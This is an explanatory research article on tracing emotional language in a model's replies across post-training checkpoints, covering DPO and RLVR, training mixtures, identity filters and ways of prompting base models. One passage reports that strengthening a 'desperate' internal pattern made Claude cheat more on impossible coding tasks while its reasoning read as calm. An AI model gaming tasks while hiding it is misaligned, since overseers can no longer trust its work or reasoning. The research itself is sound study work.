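# Tracing emotional language through the stages of language model post-training

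## Post-training stages and what counts as emotional language

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, to produce a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using far less material, usually in stages: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then often reinforcement learning.

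Fully trained assistants differ considerably in how emotional their replies are. When a user rejects an answer, some apologize in despairing language while others reply flatly. Affective expression means emotional language in a model's output, whether or not the model feels anything. If a developer saves a copy of the model after each post-training stage (a checkpoint), anyone with access to the checkpoints can measure the emotional language in each and see where it changed. Most work of this kind uses the Tülu and OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes their checkpoints.

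### One message, four kinds of training

Suppose the text is "my dog died today".

Given a message about a loss, a base model continues it as a document. The next words might be another line in the same voice ("she was fourteen and I still listen for her"), a stranger's condolences on a forum, or the second sentence of a short story. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarises a study of the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, argues that a network needs some representation of emotional differences to predict human text well, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model can therefore produce emotional language before any assistant training starts, and post-training changes how much it produces and when.

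Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies. An SFT example might pair the dog message with "I'm so sorry. Fourteen years is a long time to share a house with someone. What was she like?" Training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. This loss covers every word of the reply, including "sorry", so the model picks up the writer's manner along with the content. Often the writer is another model. For the SFT data in *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues generally kept existing replies by humans or leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones where replies were missing or came from weaker models. Each SFT example contains only one reply, so it doesn't show the model what a worse reply would look like.

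Preference tuning trains on pairs of replies, one marked better, so that the better kind becomes more likely. For the dog message, the pair might be the reply above and "I'm sorry to hear that. Here are five steps for coping with pet loss." In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each of four candidate replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and Lambert and colleagues drew the other at random from those with lower means. None of the four criteria is warmth. A warm reply can still win if the judge treats warmth as helpful, and "I'm heartbroken too" could plausibly lose marks for honesty, but the rubric alone isn't enough to tell whether either happens.

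Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. The dog message has no checkable answer, so it would not appear at this stage. The closest prompt would be "My dog died today. Write a note to my vet in exactly three paragraphs", where the program counts paragraphs and gives a cold note the same reward as a tender one.

Safety data, meaning examples that teach a model to refuse or carefully handle harmful and sensitive requests, do not have to form a separate stage. Tülu 3 includes them in its SFT mixture. A safety example might extend the message to "my dog died today and I don't see the point of going on", with a reply that takes the risk seriously and points to a crisis line. Others respond to what Lambert and colleagues call "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person ("Did you cry when your dog died?"). These examples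 are directly relevant to whether an assistant claims or denies having feelings.

### What the DPO loss rewards

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 and 3 series do their preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

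$y_w$ is the preferred reply to prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, normally the SFT checkpoint. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the larger it is, the less the model has to move away from the frozen copy to make the loss small.

$g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a reply has become since the stage began. The loss therefore falls when training raises the preferred reply's probability by a larger factor than the other's. At the first step, $g$ is 0 for both replies, and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training then doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the five-step list, with $\beta = 1$, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8, and the loss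 drops to about 0.22. The pair also affects the model less, because its gradient is multiplied by a weight that shrinks once the model orders the pair correctly (here from 0.5 to 0.2). Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make a model degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between its terms for the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply becomes less likely faster. Where both replies open with the same words, those words cancel. If every pair of condolences began "I'm so sorry", plain DPO would not directly make that phrase more or less likely. Tülu 3 divides each term by the length of its reply, so there the cancellation is exact only for replies of equal length. DPO therefore strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected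 ones, which may or may not be emotional.

### Three procedures that share the word "reward"

DPO, RLVR and an older method, reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, treat tone quite differently, though people describe all three as optimizing a reward.

In the older method, developers first train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to predict which of two replies a rater will prefer. The assistant then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

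$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL term is a penalty that grows as the assistant's distribution of replies drifts from the frozen copy's. If raters liked warmth, the reward model will tend to score warm replies higher. Because training uses newly generated replies, it can make them warmer than any in the original pairs, and only the KL penalty limits this.

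DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form of its best solution, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rearranging that expression gives an implicit reward computed from the assistant itself, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the normalising constant cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt. Training therefore needs no separate reward model and no newly generated replies, so tone affects it only as far as tone varies within a fixed set of pairs.

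RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning and the KL penalty but replaces the learned score with a check of whether the answer is correct. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one 0, on about 30,000 prompts drawn from grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with countable constraints. A reply that reaches the length limit before finishing gets a penalty of 10. The reward does not measure tone. RLVR can still alter tone, since it changes the same parameters that produce condolences, but a shift at this stage would need a different explanation from a shift under DPO.

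This does not apply to every model trained with RL. For the Think versions of *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues extended the reinforcement-learning data to "non-verifiable domains", including general chat. A dog message could appear in that data, and how the reply reads would affect its reward.

### Four kinds of affective expression, and denial

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
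|---|---|---|
| Claimed feeling | A first-person statement by the model that it has an emotion | "I am heartbroken about your dog." |
| Emotional tone | Emotional colouring of the wording, whoever the emotion belongs to | "What a cruel, empty sort of day." |
| Empathy towards the user | Recognising the user's emotion and responding to it | "That sounds so painful. Of course you miss her." |
| Distress under pressure | Frustration, despair or self-reproach when a task goes badly or the user keeps rejecting answers | "I've ruined this eulogy again. I give up." |
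| Denial of feeling | A statement by the model that it has no emotions or inner states | "As an AI, I don't have feelings." |

Denials of feeling do not count as affective expression and need their own measure, because a model can stop claiming feelings without starting to deny them.

Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 human-like behaviours into four categories, and separates expressions of internal states from relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation. In 960 simulated five-turn conversations with each of four assistants (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large), relationship-building was the most frequent category for all four. Of the 14 behaviours, only validation and the use of "I" appeared in more than half of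 each assistant's messages. A score that pooled the categories would mostly measure how often an assistant validates the user. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) also separates self-reference ("As an AI language model, I…") from empathy ("I completely understand").

Some phrases fit more than one category of emotional language. Read literally, "I completely understand" and "I'm so sorry" are claims about a mental state, but as conventional replies to bad news they are closer to empathy. A scoring rule has to classify such phrases the same way at every checkpoint.

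The stronger reason to separate the measures is that one training stage could move them in opposite directions. For example, a model's typical answer to the dog message might change from "I'm heartbroken" to "As an AI I don't have feelings, but I'm so sorry, and I'd love to hear about her." The model would then claim feelings less, deny them more, and express more empathy, yet a single emotionality score might barely change.

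Evidence for this kind of divergence is suggestive so far. Anthropic found that post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the activation of internal patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) seems to have gone down, while valence (how pleasant it is) shows no single direction, since enthusiasm is pleasant and exasperation is not. These results measure activity inside the network, not how often the model uses emotional words. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) covers only distress. Rejecting a model's answers raised its judged frustration in all three settings that used rejection, and every indicator moved towards distress, but where the effect was largest depended on the indicator. If measures of one kind of expression differ that much on the size of an effect, pooling four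 kinds is hard to defend.

### Expression is not evidence of feeling

None of these measures can show that a model feels anything. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders collected dramatic outputs from Google's Gemma, including "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". They concluded that they could not tell from their behavioural evidence whether such outputs came from coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or statistical patterns in the training text. Anthropic also states that its findings do not establish whether language models have subjective experiences.

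The emotion a model expresses can also differ from the internal patterns that influence its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern in Claude during impossible coding tasks, the model cheated more, in some cases with reasoning that read as calm and methodical. A training stage that removes distress from the text may therefore leave the underlying representation unchanged, and checkpoint scores would not show whether it had, because they measure only the text.

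### Why the two endpoints are not enough

Soligo and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants in three families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Because a base model does not reliably answer chat messages, they supplied the opening words of a reply (a prefill) and scored what each model wrote next for frustration from 0 to 10. The base models behaved much alike. Given a neutral opening, the Gemma assistant showed strong frustration (5 or more) in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the Qwen and OLMo assistants. This is direct evidence that the families' emotional language diverges in post-training. The researchers say they could not isolate what amplified distress in Gemma without checkpoints or details of its post-training, and they suggest studying what suppresses it in OLMo, where this material is public.

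The limit is arithmetical. Write $M$ for any measure, such as the share of replies that claim a feeling. Then

$$M_{\text{final}} - M_{\text{base}} = (M_{\text{SFT}} - M_{\text{base}}) + (M_{\text{DPO}} - M_{\text{SFT}}) + (M_{\text{final}} - M_{\text{DPO}})$$

Each bracket is a stage difference, the measure's value after a stage minus its value before. Comparing only the endpoints gives the left-hand side but not the three differences on the right. A total of zero could mean that no stage changed the measure, or that SFT added a lot of warmth and DPO removed all of it.

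A later training stage can partly reverse a change made by an earlier one, at least in a related behaviour. On Lambert and colleagues' average of six safety tests, the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters) scored 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. Comparing only the first and last scores shows a loss of 1.0 and misses the fall of 2.2 and recovery of 1.2. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell at both steps, from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. These scores measure safety, not emotional language, and a difference of a point or two may be noise.

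With a checkpoint from every stage, researchers could in principle measure whether demonstrations or rewards shape affective expression more. Small fine-tuning experiments on finished assistants give conflicting results, and they don't show what the original stages did. Soligo and colleagues found that SFT on 650 calm replies failed to reduce Gemma's distress, while DPO on 280 pairs cut its rate of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, however, training on demonstrations reduced the rise in judged frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. The demonstrations were 6,000 of a model's own correct mathematics solutions, retold in a calm tone, and 1,500 episodes of finding and fixing an error.

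The other question is which emotional language appears only with safety training. Comparing stages is not enough to answer this when safety examples are mixed with ordinary chat in the training data, as in Tülu 3, because the SFT checkpoint reflects both.

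## Choosing a checkpoint series and establishing what each stage contained

To measure what a training stage changed, a researcher needs two checkpoints that differ only by that stage, and explaining the change also requires the stage's training data. Few developers publish either the checkpoints or the data. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous assistants, had released its post-training data.

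Three series from Ai2 come close to meeting both conditions. Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Ai2's own base models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained new base models and split post-training into two branches, one for Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and one for Instruct models, which answer directly.

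| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes (billions of parameters) | 8, 70, 405 | 7, 13, 32 | 7, 32 |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 | Ai2's own | Ai2's own |
| Checkpoints by stage | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, final model after several rounds of RLVR | SFT, DPO and RL in each branch; RL-Zero models (7B), which go straight from base to RL |
| Pretraining data | Not public | Public | Public |
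| Post-training data | One SFT mixture, a preference mixture for each size, RLVR prompts | SFT and preference mixtures for each size, RLVR prompts | SFT, DPO and RL data for each branch |
| Checkpoints within a stage | None listed | Thousands of intermediate checkpoints across the release | Every checkpoint from base training; two points on the 32B Think RL run |

Checkpoints saved during a stage show how early in that stage a change happens, which comparing only the models from before and after it can't. Ai2 documents these intermediate checkpoints best for base training, so anyone planning a step-by-step analysis of SFT or DPO should confirm on the model pages that they exist for those stages.

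The 32B Think model has one useful pair of checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues stopped its reinforcement learning at 750 steps for the Olmo 3 release, then continued the same run on the same data to 2,300 steps and called the result Olmo 3.1. Between the two checkpoints, the model's average safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The RL data has no safety category, although some of its chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, which does. Neither score measures emotion, but the size of the safety change suggests that the effect of RL depends heavily on when the developer stopped training.

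### What the mixtures contain

| Mixture | Size | Conversation | Safety | Who wrote the replies | Who ranked or scored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 939,344 prompts | 12% | 12% | Mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o; some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | No ranking |
| Tülu 3 preference, 8B | 271,409 pairs | At least 10% | No separate category | A pool of models, including the SFT checkpoint | GPT-4o |
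| Tülu 3 preference, 70B | 334,302 pairs | At least 33% | No separate category | The same kind of pool | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think SFT, 7B | 2,268,468 examples | 4% | 4% | DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B | No ranking |
| Olmo 3 Think DPO | 200,000 pairs | 21% | 6% | Qwen3 32B (preferred), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | No judge |
| Olmo 3 Think RL | 104,869 prompts | 20% | None listed | The model in training | Automatic checks; Qwen3 32B for chat |

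The percentages are sums of the counts that Lambert and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues give for each source. For SFT and DPO, "conversation" means general chat collections, chiefly WildChat, a large set of real conversations between users and chatbots. The Tülu 3 preference figures are minimums because they count only the pairs labelled as WildChat, and the prompts reused from SFT include more. For RL, the 20% is the category that Ettinger and colleagues call general chat, a third of which is college-level exam questions.

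Conversation is a small part of Tülu 3's SFT data, and GPT-4 wrote most of the assistant's replies in it. Of the 116,872 general prompts, 100,000 come from WildChat conversations with GPT-4, and volunteers and paid annotators wrote most of the rest. If Tülu 3 answers bereaved users more warmly after SFT than its base model did, the first explanation to check is that it learned this from GPT-4's replies. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model without WildChat, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests chat responses, fell from 12.4 to 7.5, while most other scores moved by a point or two.

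Counting examples probably overstates the influence of conversation. Tülu 3's SFT weights every token equally in the loss, so a long mathematics solution contributes more than a two-sentence condolence. Mathematics and coding make up half of its examples. In Olmo 3's Think SFT, mathematics, science and code make up 72% of the examples, and the replies include long reasoning traces.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused many of the WildChat prompts from Tülu 3, added more, and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and replies. The same user message about a death could therefore appear in both series' training data, with GPT-4's answer in Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1's in Olmo 3. Comparing the two SFT checkpoints can't isolate the effect of which model wrote the replies, because the base models and the rest of the data also differ. Still, the difference in replies is a reason not to assume that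 SFT has one typical effect on tone.

The training data for the Instruct branch builds on the OLMo 2 instruction mixture. It adds examples of calling external tools and replaces replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

### Where the preference pairs come from

Most Tülu 3 preference pairs compare replies from models other than the one being trained. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and collected a reply from each. Replies by the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint appear in a dedicated set of only 19,444 pairs, 7% of the 8B mixture and 6% of the 70B one. If the model becomes less effusive after DPO, it may have learned this from a contrast between two other models, even if none of its own effusive replies were rejected.

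Lambert and colleagues tried four judges besides GPT-4o on the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. So the choice of judge hardly affects capability, but it could still affect warmth, which none of the benchmarks measure.

The 8B and 70B models also trained on different preference pairs. The 70B mixture includes 82,783 additional WildChat pairs, which raises the share labelled as WildChat from 10% to 33%. The 8B mixture instead includes 19,890 pairs about following precise instructions. The rejected reply in each of these pairs answers a version of the prompt with one constraint relaxed, so it fails on the constraint rather than on tone. If DPO changes emotional language more at 70B than at 8B, the difference in data is therefore at least as good an explanation as the difference in size.

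Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's Think pairs without a judge. They took the preferred reply from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, assuming that the larger model reasons better. They showed that the contrast between the replies matters, since further SFT on the preferred replies alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

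This design can change a model's emotional language in ways that nobody judged to be better. If Qwen3 32B writes plainer condolences than Qwen3 0.6B, which might, for instance, repeat "I'm so sorry" several times, DPO pushes Olmo 3 towards plainness. A researcher can check for such a contrast by scoring both responses in each published pair.

In the Instruct branch, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs ranked by a GPT judge, synthetic multi-turn conversations, and adjustments that favour concise replies. Shorter replies leave less room for sympathy, so a raw count of emotional words could fall after this stage even if each sentence is as warm as before. Comparing the rate per reply with the rate per hundred words would help distinguish shorter replies from less emotional wording.

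### Safety data has no stage of its own

None of the three series has a stage devoted to safety. The safety examples in Tülu 3's SFT mixture come from three collections: CoCoNot (10,983 prompts), which covers requests a model should not simply comply with, and WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix (50,000 each), which mix direct and adversarial requests, some harmful and some harmless. Lambert and colleagues also list 63,695 prompts from these collections for preference tuning, probably among those they reused from SFT.

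CoCoNot matters most for claims and denials of feeling, because its categories include "humanizing" requests, which treat a model as a person. It makes up 1.2% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts, and only some of those are humanizing requests. It makes up under 0.5% of Olmo 3's Think SFT data, where DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies. Even a small share could have a large effect, because ordinary chat contains few questions such as whether the assistant cried, so the model has few other examples to learn from.

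Ettinger and colleagues reuse the three safety collections in both SFT and DPO, and Walsh and colleagues follow the Tülu 3 recipe, so comparing stages can't isolate the effect of safety training in any of the three series. Isolating it requires retraining without the safety data. Lambert and colleagues did this for the 8B SFT model, but they evaluated the retrained model only on standard benchmarks.

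### Filters that change how a model describes itself

Denials of feeling often come inside a longer self-description, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings, and my knowledge ends in 2021." Developers have reasons unrelated to emotion to delete text like this. A new model shouldn't claim to come from another company or give another model's training cutoff date.

Lambert and colleagues removed replies that contained information about models or their developers, as well as examples with keywords such as "OpenAI". They also wrote their own answers to 24 fixed prompts and included each ten times. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deleted examples that mentioned other developers or date cutoffs, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. Before training the 32B model, they filtered the data again to remove replies in which the assistant took on another model's identity, so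 the 7B and 32B versions learned to describe themselves from slightly different data.

Such a filter removes whole examples, so the denial of feeling in the sentence above would disappear along with the date. The phrase "As an AI language model", a common opening for such denials, would also become rarer. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues applied the identity filter to the preferred reply in each preference pair and deliberately did not filter the rejected one. Statements such as "I am Qwen, an AI assistant" can then remain only in the rejected replies, where DPO makes them less likely.

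These are inferences from the recipes, and the filters' effect on denials would need to be measured. But if one series denies feelings less often than another, a rule about dates may be the reason. Ettinger and colleagues publish their filter scripts, so researchers can count how many denials each rule removed before attributing the difference to safety data.

### Checkpoints that don't match their labels

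The Instruct branch of Olmo 3 holds the most serious trap. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT model, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this raised an intermediate 7B model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Subtracting the base model's value from the Instruct SFT model's therefore adds together two trainings:

$$M_{\text{Instruct SFT}} - M_{\text{base}} = (M_{\text{Think SFT}} - M_{\text{base}}) + (M_{\text{Instruct SFT}} - M_{\text{Think SFT}})$$

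If the Instruct model sounds like DeepSeek R1 when it consoles someone, the first term may be responsible, even though the Instruct data contains no reasoning traces. To measure the effect of the Instruct SFT stage, the researcher should use the Think SFT checkpoint as the "before" model.

The label "base" can also be misleading, because both OLMo series include instruction data in mid-training, a short final phase of pretraining on selected text. The high-quality portion of OLMo 2's mid-training pool contains about 833 billion tokens, of which 17 billion come from FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. Ettinger and colleagues put both instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. Some of the change that seems to come from SFT may therefore have happened in mid-training, in which case the base-to-SFT difference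 will be too small. For Olmo 3, the checkpoint from before mid-training can serve as an earlier baseline.

The same problem is harder to detect in Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. Meta has not published Llama 3.1's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many chatbot transcripts it contains. If the base model already answers a grieving user with "As an AI", the phrase could come from transcripts on the web, and searching Tülu 3's own data would not reveal that source.

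Some published checkpoints are averages of several models or the best of several runs. Olmo 3's Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates, so the saved steps of either run would not lead exactly to it. OLMo 2's base models average three or four runs. Lambert and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with several random seeds and kept the best run at each size. Average benchmark scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 over five seeds at 8B, and from 70.0 to 72.6 over three at 70B. Models trained with different seeds may also differ in emotional tone, possibly by more, since no one selected for it.

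The last stage of Tülu 3 also differs by model size. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on mathematics and instruction-following. For the 405B model, they dropped the instruction-following and grade-school mathematics data from RLVR and stopped after 75 steps because they ran out of computing budget. Finding no change at 405B would therefore be only weak evidence about RLVR in general.

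### Other lineages

Comparing Tülu 3 with OLMo 2 tests whether a finding depends on the base model, because the two series use nearly the same post-training recipe on different bases. If claims of feelings become less frequent after SFT in both, a peculiarity of Llama 3.1 is an unlikely explanation. But the two series share much of their post-training data, so GPT-4's replies in that data could have caused the drop in both. Testing that requires a model series with different post-training data.

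Several checkpoint series exist outside Ai2. Zephyr, SmolLM2 and InternLM2 each have base, SFT and aligned releases. Zephyr starts from the French company Mistral's 7B model and uses DPO after SFT, whereas InternLM2, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ends with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. InternLM2 is therefore the more informative contrast for testing whether a model's replies become warmer when it trains on new replies scored by a reward model than when it trains on fixed pairs of replies. Ettinger and colleagues note that SmolLM3 went through SFT and DPO with no reinforcement learning, and they count Marin and Apertus among the projects that publish data throughout training.

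Other checkpoint series are usually less well documented than Tülu 3, and each differs from it in several ways at once, so they are better for checking whether a pattern recurs than for explaining it.

### Which series suits which question

- **Do demonstrations, preferences or checkable rewards change affective expression more?** Tülu 3 8B is the place to start. Each checkpoint continues from the previous one, each stage has a published mixture, and the RLVR reward contains no judgement of tone. The 70B model is a useful second case, but the two don't give a fair test of size.
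- **Does the answer depend on the base model?** Run the same measurements on OLMo 2, and treat its several rounds of RLVR as one stage unless the intermediate models are available.
- **Where did a particular phrase come from?** Use OLMo 2 or Olmo 3, because a search can cover pretraining as well as post-training.
- **Does rewarding chat quality change tone?** Olmo 3 Think 32B suits this best, with checkpoints after DPO, after 750 RL steps and after 2,300. Mathematics, coding and instruction-following are in the same RL mixture, so a shift would not by itself implicate the chat judge.
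- **Can reinforcement learning change tone without any demonstrations?** Compare the Olmo 3 base model with the RL-Zero models, which come in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general tasks.
- **Which emotional language comes from safety training?** No published series can answer this by subtraction. The SFT checkpoints can show when denials appear, and the data can show which examples contain them, but the causal question needs a model trained without those examples.

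## Prompting each checkpoint and scoring the emotion in its replies

A difference in emotion between two training stages is meaningful only if both checkpoints were measured the same way. This is easy for SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints because they all answer chat messages. Base models often don't, so researchers have to elicit text another way, and each of the usual ways can add or hide emotion. The scoring tools also make errors, some of which become more common as training goes on.

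### Getting a usable reply from a base model

When a base model continues "my dog died today" in the owner's voice, scoring the continuation as a reply will give it a high grief score. The SFT checkpoint's "I'm so sorry, what was she like?" will score as calmer. The main change is in who is speaking, but the scores will make it look as if SFT removed emotion.

Prefilling avoids this by starting every checkpoint partway through the same assistant reply. Soligo and colleagues took 20 of Gemma's high-frustration replies, 10 to impossible number puzzles and 10 to ordinary questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark where emotional language began. They cut each puzzle reply both 20 tokens in, to see whether a model introduces distress from a neutral start, and at the first emotional phrase, to see whether it continues distress already present. They cut the other replies only at the emotional phrase,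 because without further rejections the early cut produced almost no emotion. Claude then paraphrased each opening so that Gemma wouldn't have the advantage of its own style. Each model wrote 50 continuations per opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

Paraphrasing can change the emotion. In one example, "incredibly frustrated with myself" became "extremely annoyed with myself", and "My apologies!" became "I'm so sorry!" The paraphrases are close to the originals, but a team using the method should score the openings before and after paraphrasing to check that the level of emotion hasn't changed.

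The paraphrase also covered only the last turn, so the earlier assistant turns stayed in Gemma's words. Earlier turns strongly affect later replies in this setting. When Soligo and colleagues replaced a model's previous answers with a placeholder, about 14% of its replies to impossible puzzles scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when those answers were left in. Giving every checkpoint the same history is fair, but it means that none of them is reacting to its own earlier replies.

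A prefill can also hide emotion, because it replaces the first words of the reply, where condolences ("I'm so sorry") and denials of feeling ("As an AI") tend to appear. A prefill that begins "Losing a dog after fourteen years" leaves out both. Prefills therefore work better for measuring distress, which builds up during a reply, than for measuring empathy or claims and denials of feeling. For the post-trained checkpoints, a researcher can run each prompt with and without the prefill and use the difference to estimate what the prefill hides. This isn't possible for the base model.

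The second method is few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few example questions with answers before the real question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) used three examples to get answers from the base models of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The paper studies the similarity of models' replies, and only two of its 25 measures concern emotion. It ran each base model twice, once with lists and bold text in the examples and once with that formatting removed. It then used a Qwen model to discard replies that were irrelevant or incomplete, or that contained leaked text such as logs.

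| Model | Discarded, plain examples | Discarded, formatted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 17.7% | 9.0% |

The final Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, which needed no examples, lost 1.5% and 1.7% of their replies. Removing the formatting roughly doubled the losses from one base model and more than doubled them from the other, even though the examples had the same content. Qiu and colleagues treated the base models as a reference point rather than a comparable stage, and drew their conclusions from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

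When measuring emotion, the tone of the examples is at least as big a concern as their formatting. A base model that has just read three cheerful answers will probably write a cheerful fourth, and flat examples may lead it to answer a bereaved user flatly. One way to handle this is to run the base model with a flat set and a warm set of examples, and treat the two results as a range. If the SFT checkpoint's value falls inside that range, the data can't show that SFT changed anything.

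The filter that Qiu and colleagues used would also cause problems in a study of emotion because it rejects refusals and replies that repeat the same sentence. A reply such as "I'm an AI, so I can't say how I feel" could easily count as a refusal. The rubric of Soligo and colleagues reserves scores of 9 and 10 for text like a repeated despairing phrase, so a coherence filter would delete the most distressed replies in the sample. It's safer to label such replies than to discard them.

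The third method is to send every checkpoint the same prompt and accept any form of answer. The clearest example is *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026). For this paper, researchers at Pennsylvania State University assembled 270 short scenarios, each beginning "Imagine that you recently" and ending with the emotion the person felt. They asked people and models the same questions about each scenario, such as how pleasant it was, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 11. The models included six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Each query contained only one question so that question order couldn't affect the answers.

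When the answer is a single number, a script can search the reply for it instead of requiring an exact format, so "I'd say 9, because..." counts as 9. This method can misread some replies. A base model may repeat the scale ("from 1 to 11"), which a careless script would record as 1. A post-trained model may reply that it has no experiences to rate, which the script will record as unreadable even though it is a denial of feeling. The results should include the share of unreadable answers at each checkpoint.

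Ratings also miss most of affective expression. They measure how a model judges an emotional situation, which is related, but a model can answer "9" without any emotion in its wording. And because the prompt names the emotion, the answer can't show whether the model would have mentioned it unprompted.

Each of these methods also requires a choice of template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Assistants learn a particular template during post-training, and a base model may not have been trained on it. Soligo and colleagues tested how much the template matters by putting a whole conversation, including the model's previous answers, into one user message as ordinary text. By the eighth turn, the mean frustration score on impossible puzzles was 5.7, and 77% of replies scored 5 or more, about the same as with the normal template. The content of a conversation therefore seems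 to affect distress more than its format does, which is some support for using one plain transcript at every checkpoint.

The same may not hold for claims and denials of feeling. The template helps indicate to a model that an AI assistant is speaking, and some templates add a default system message that makes this explicit. A team should run the post-trained checkpoints both ways and record the exact text the template inserts.

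### A prompt set for the four kinds of expression

Each kind of emotional expression needs its own prompts, and each prompt needs a control on the same topic without the emotional pull. The examples below are invented, except for the last row, which follows Soligo and colleagues.

| Kind | Prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed feeling, and denial | "What was the hardest part of your week?" | "What is a nurse's working week like?" |
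| Emotional tone | "Describe a harbour at night in a few sentences." | "What equipment does a harbour need?" |
| Empathy towards the user | "My dog died today." | "How do I cancel a pet insurance policy?" |
| Distress under pressure | An impossible number puzzle, followed by repeated rejections | The same puzzle, followed by "Continue" or "Okay" |

To measure claimed feelings, indirect questions are more useful than "Do you have feelings?", which post-training data may have taught the model to answer with a fixed formula. Ordinary chat contains plenty of indirect questions. In one prompt that Qiu and colleagues drew from real conversations, the user asks the model how it feels about its college classes moving online. A model could answer as a student, claim a feeling as an AI, or deny having any, so the scorer needs a category for each. Direct questions are worth including too, as a separate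 group.

Qiu and colleagues removed instructions such as "in Hemingway's style" from their prompts, and the tone prompts should leave out such instructions too. If a user asks for a mournful style, the reply shows how well the model follows instructions but little about its default tone. The empathy prompts should include good news as well as bad. With only bad news, a checkpoint that became more sympathetic could look the same as one that became gloomier.

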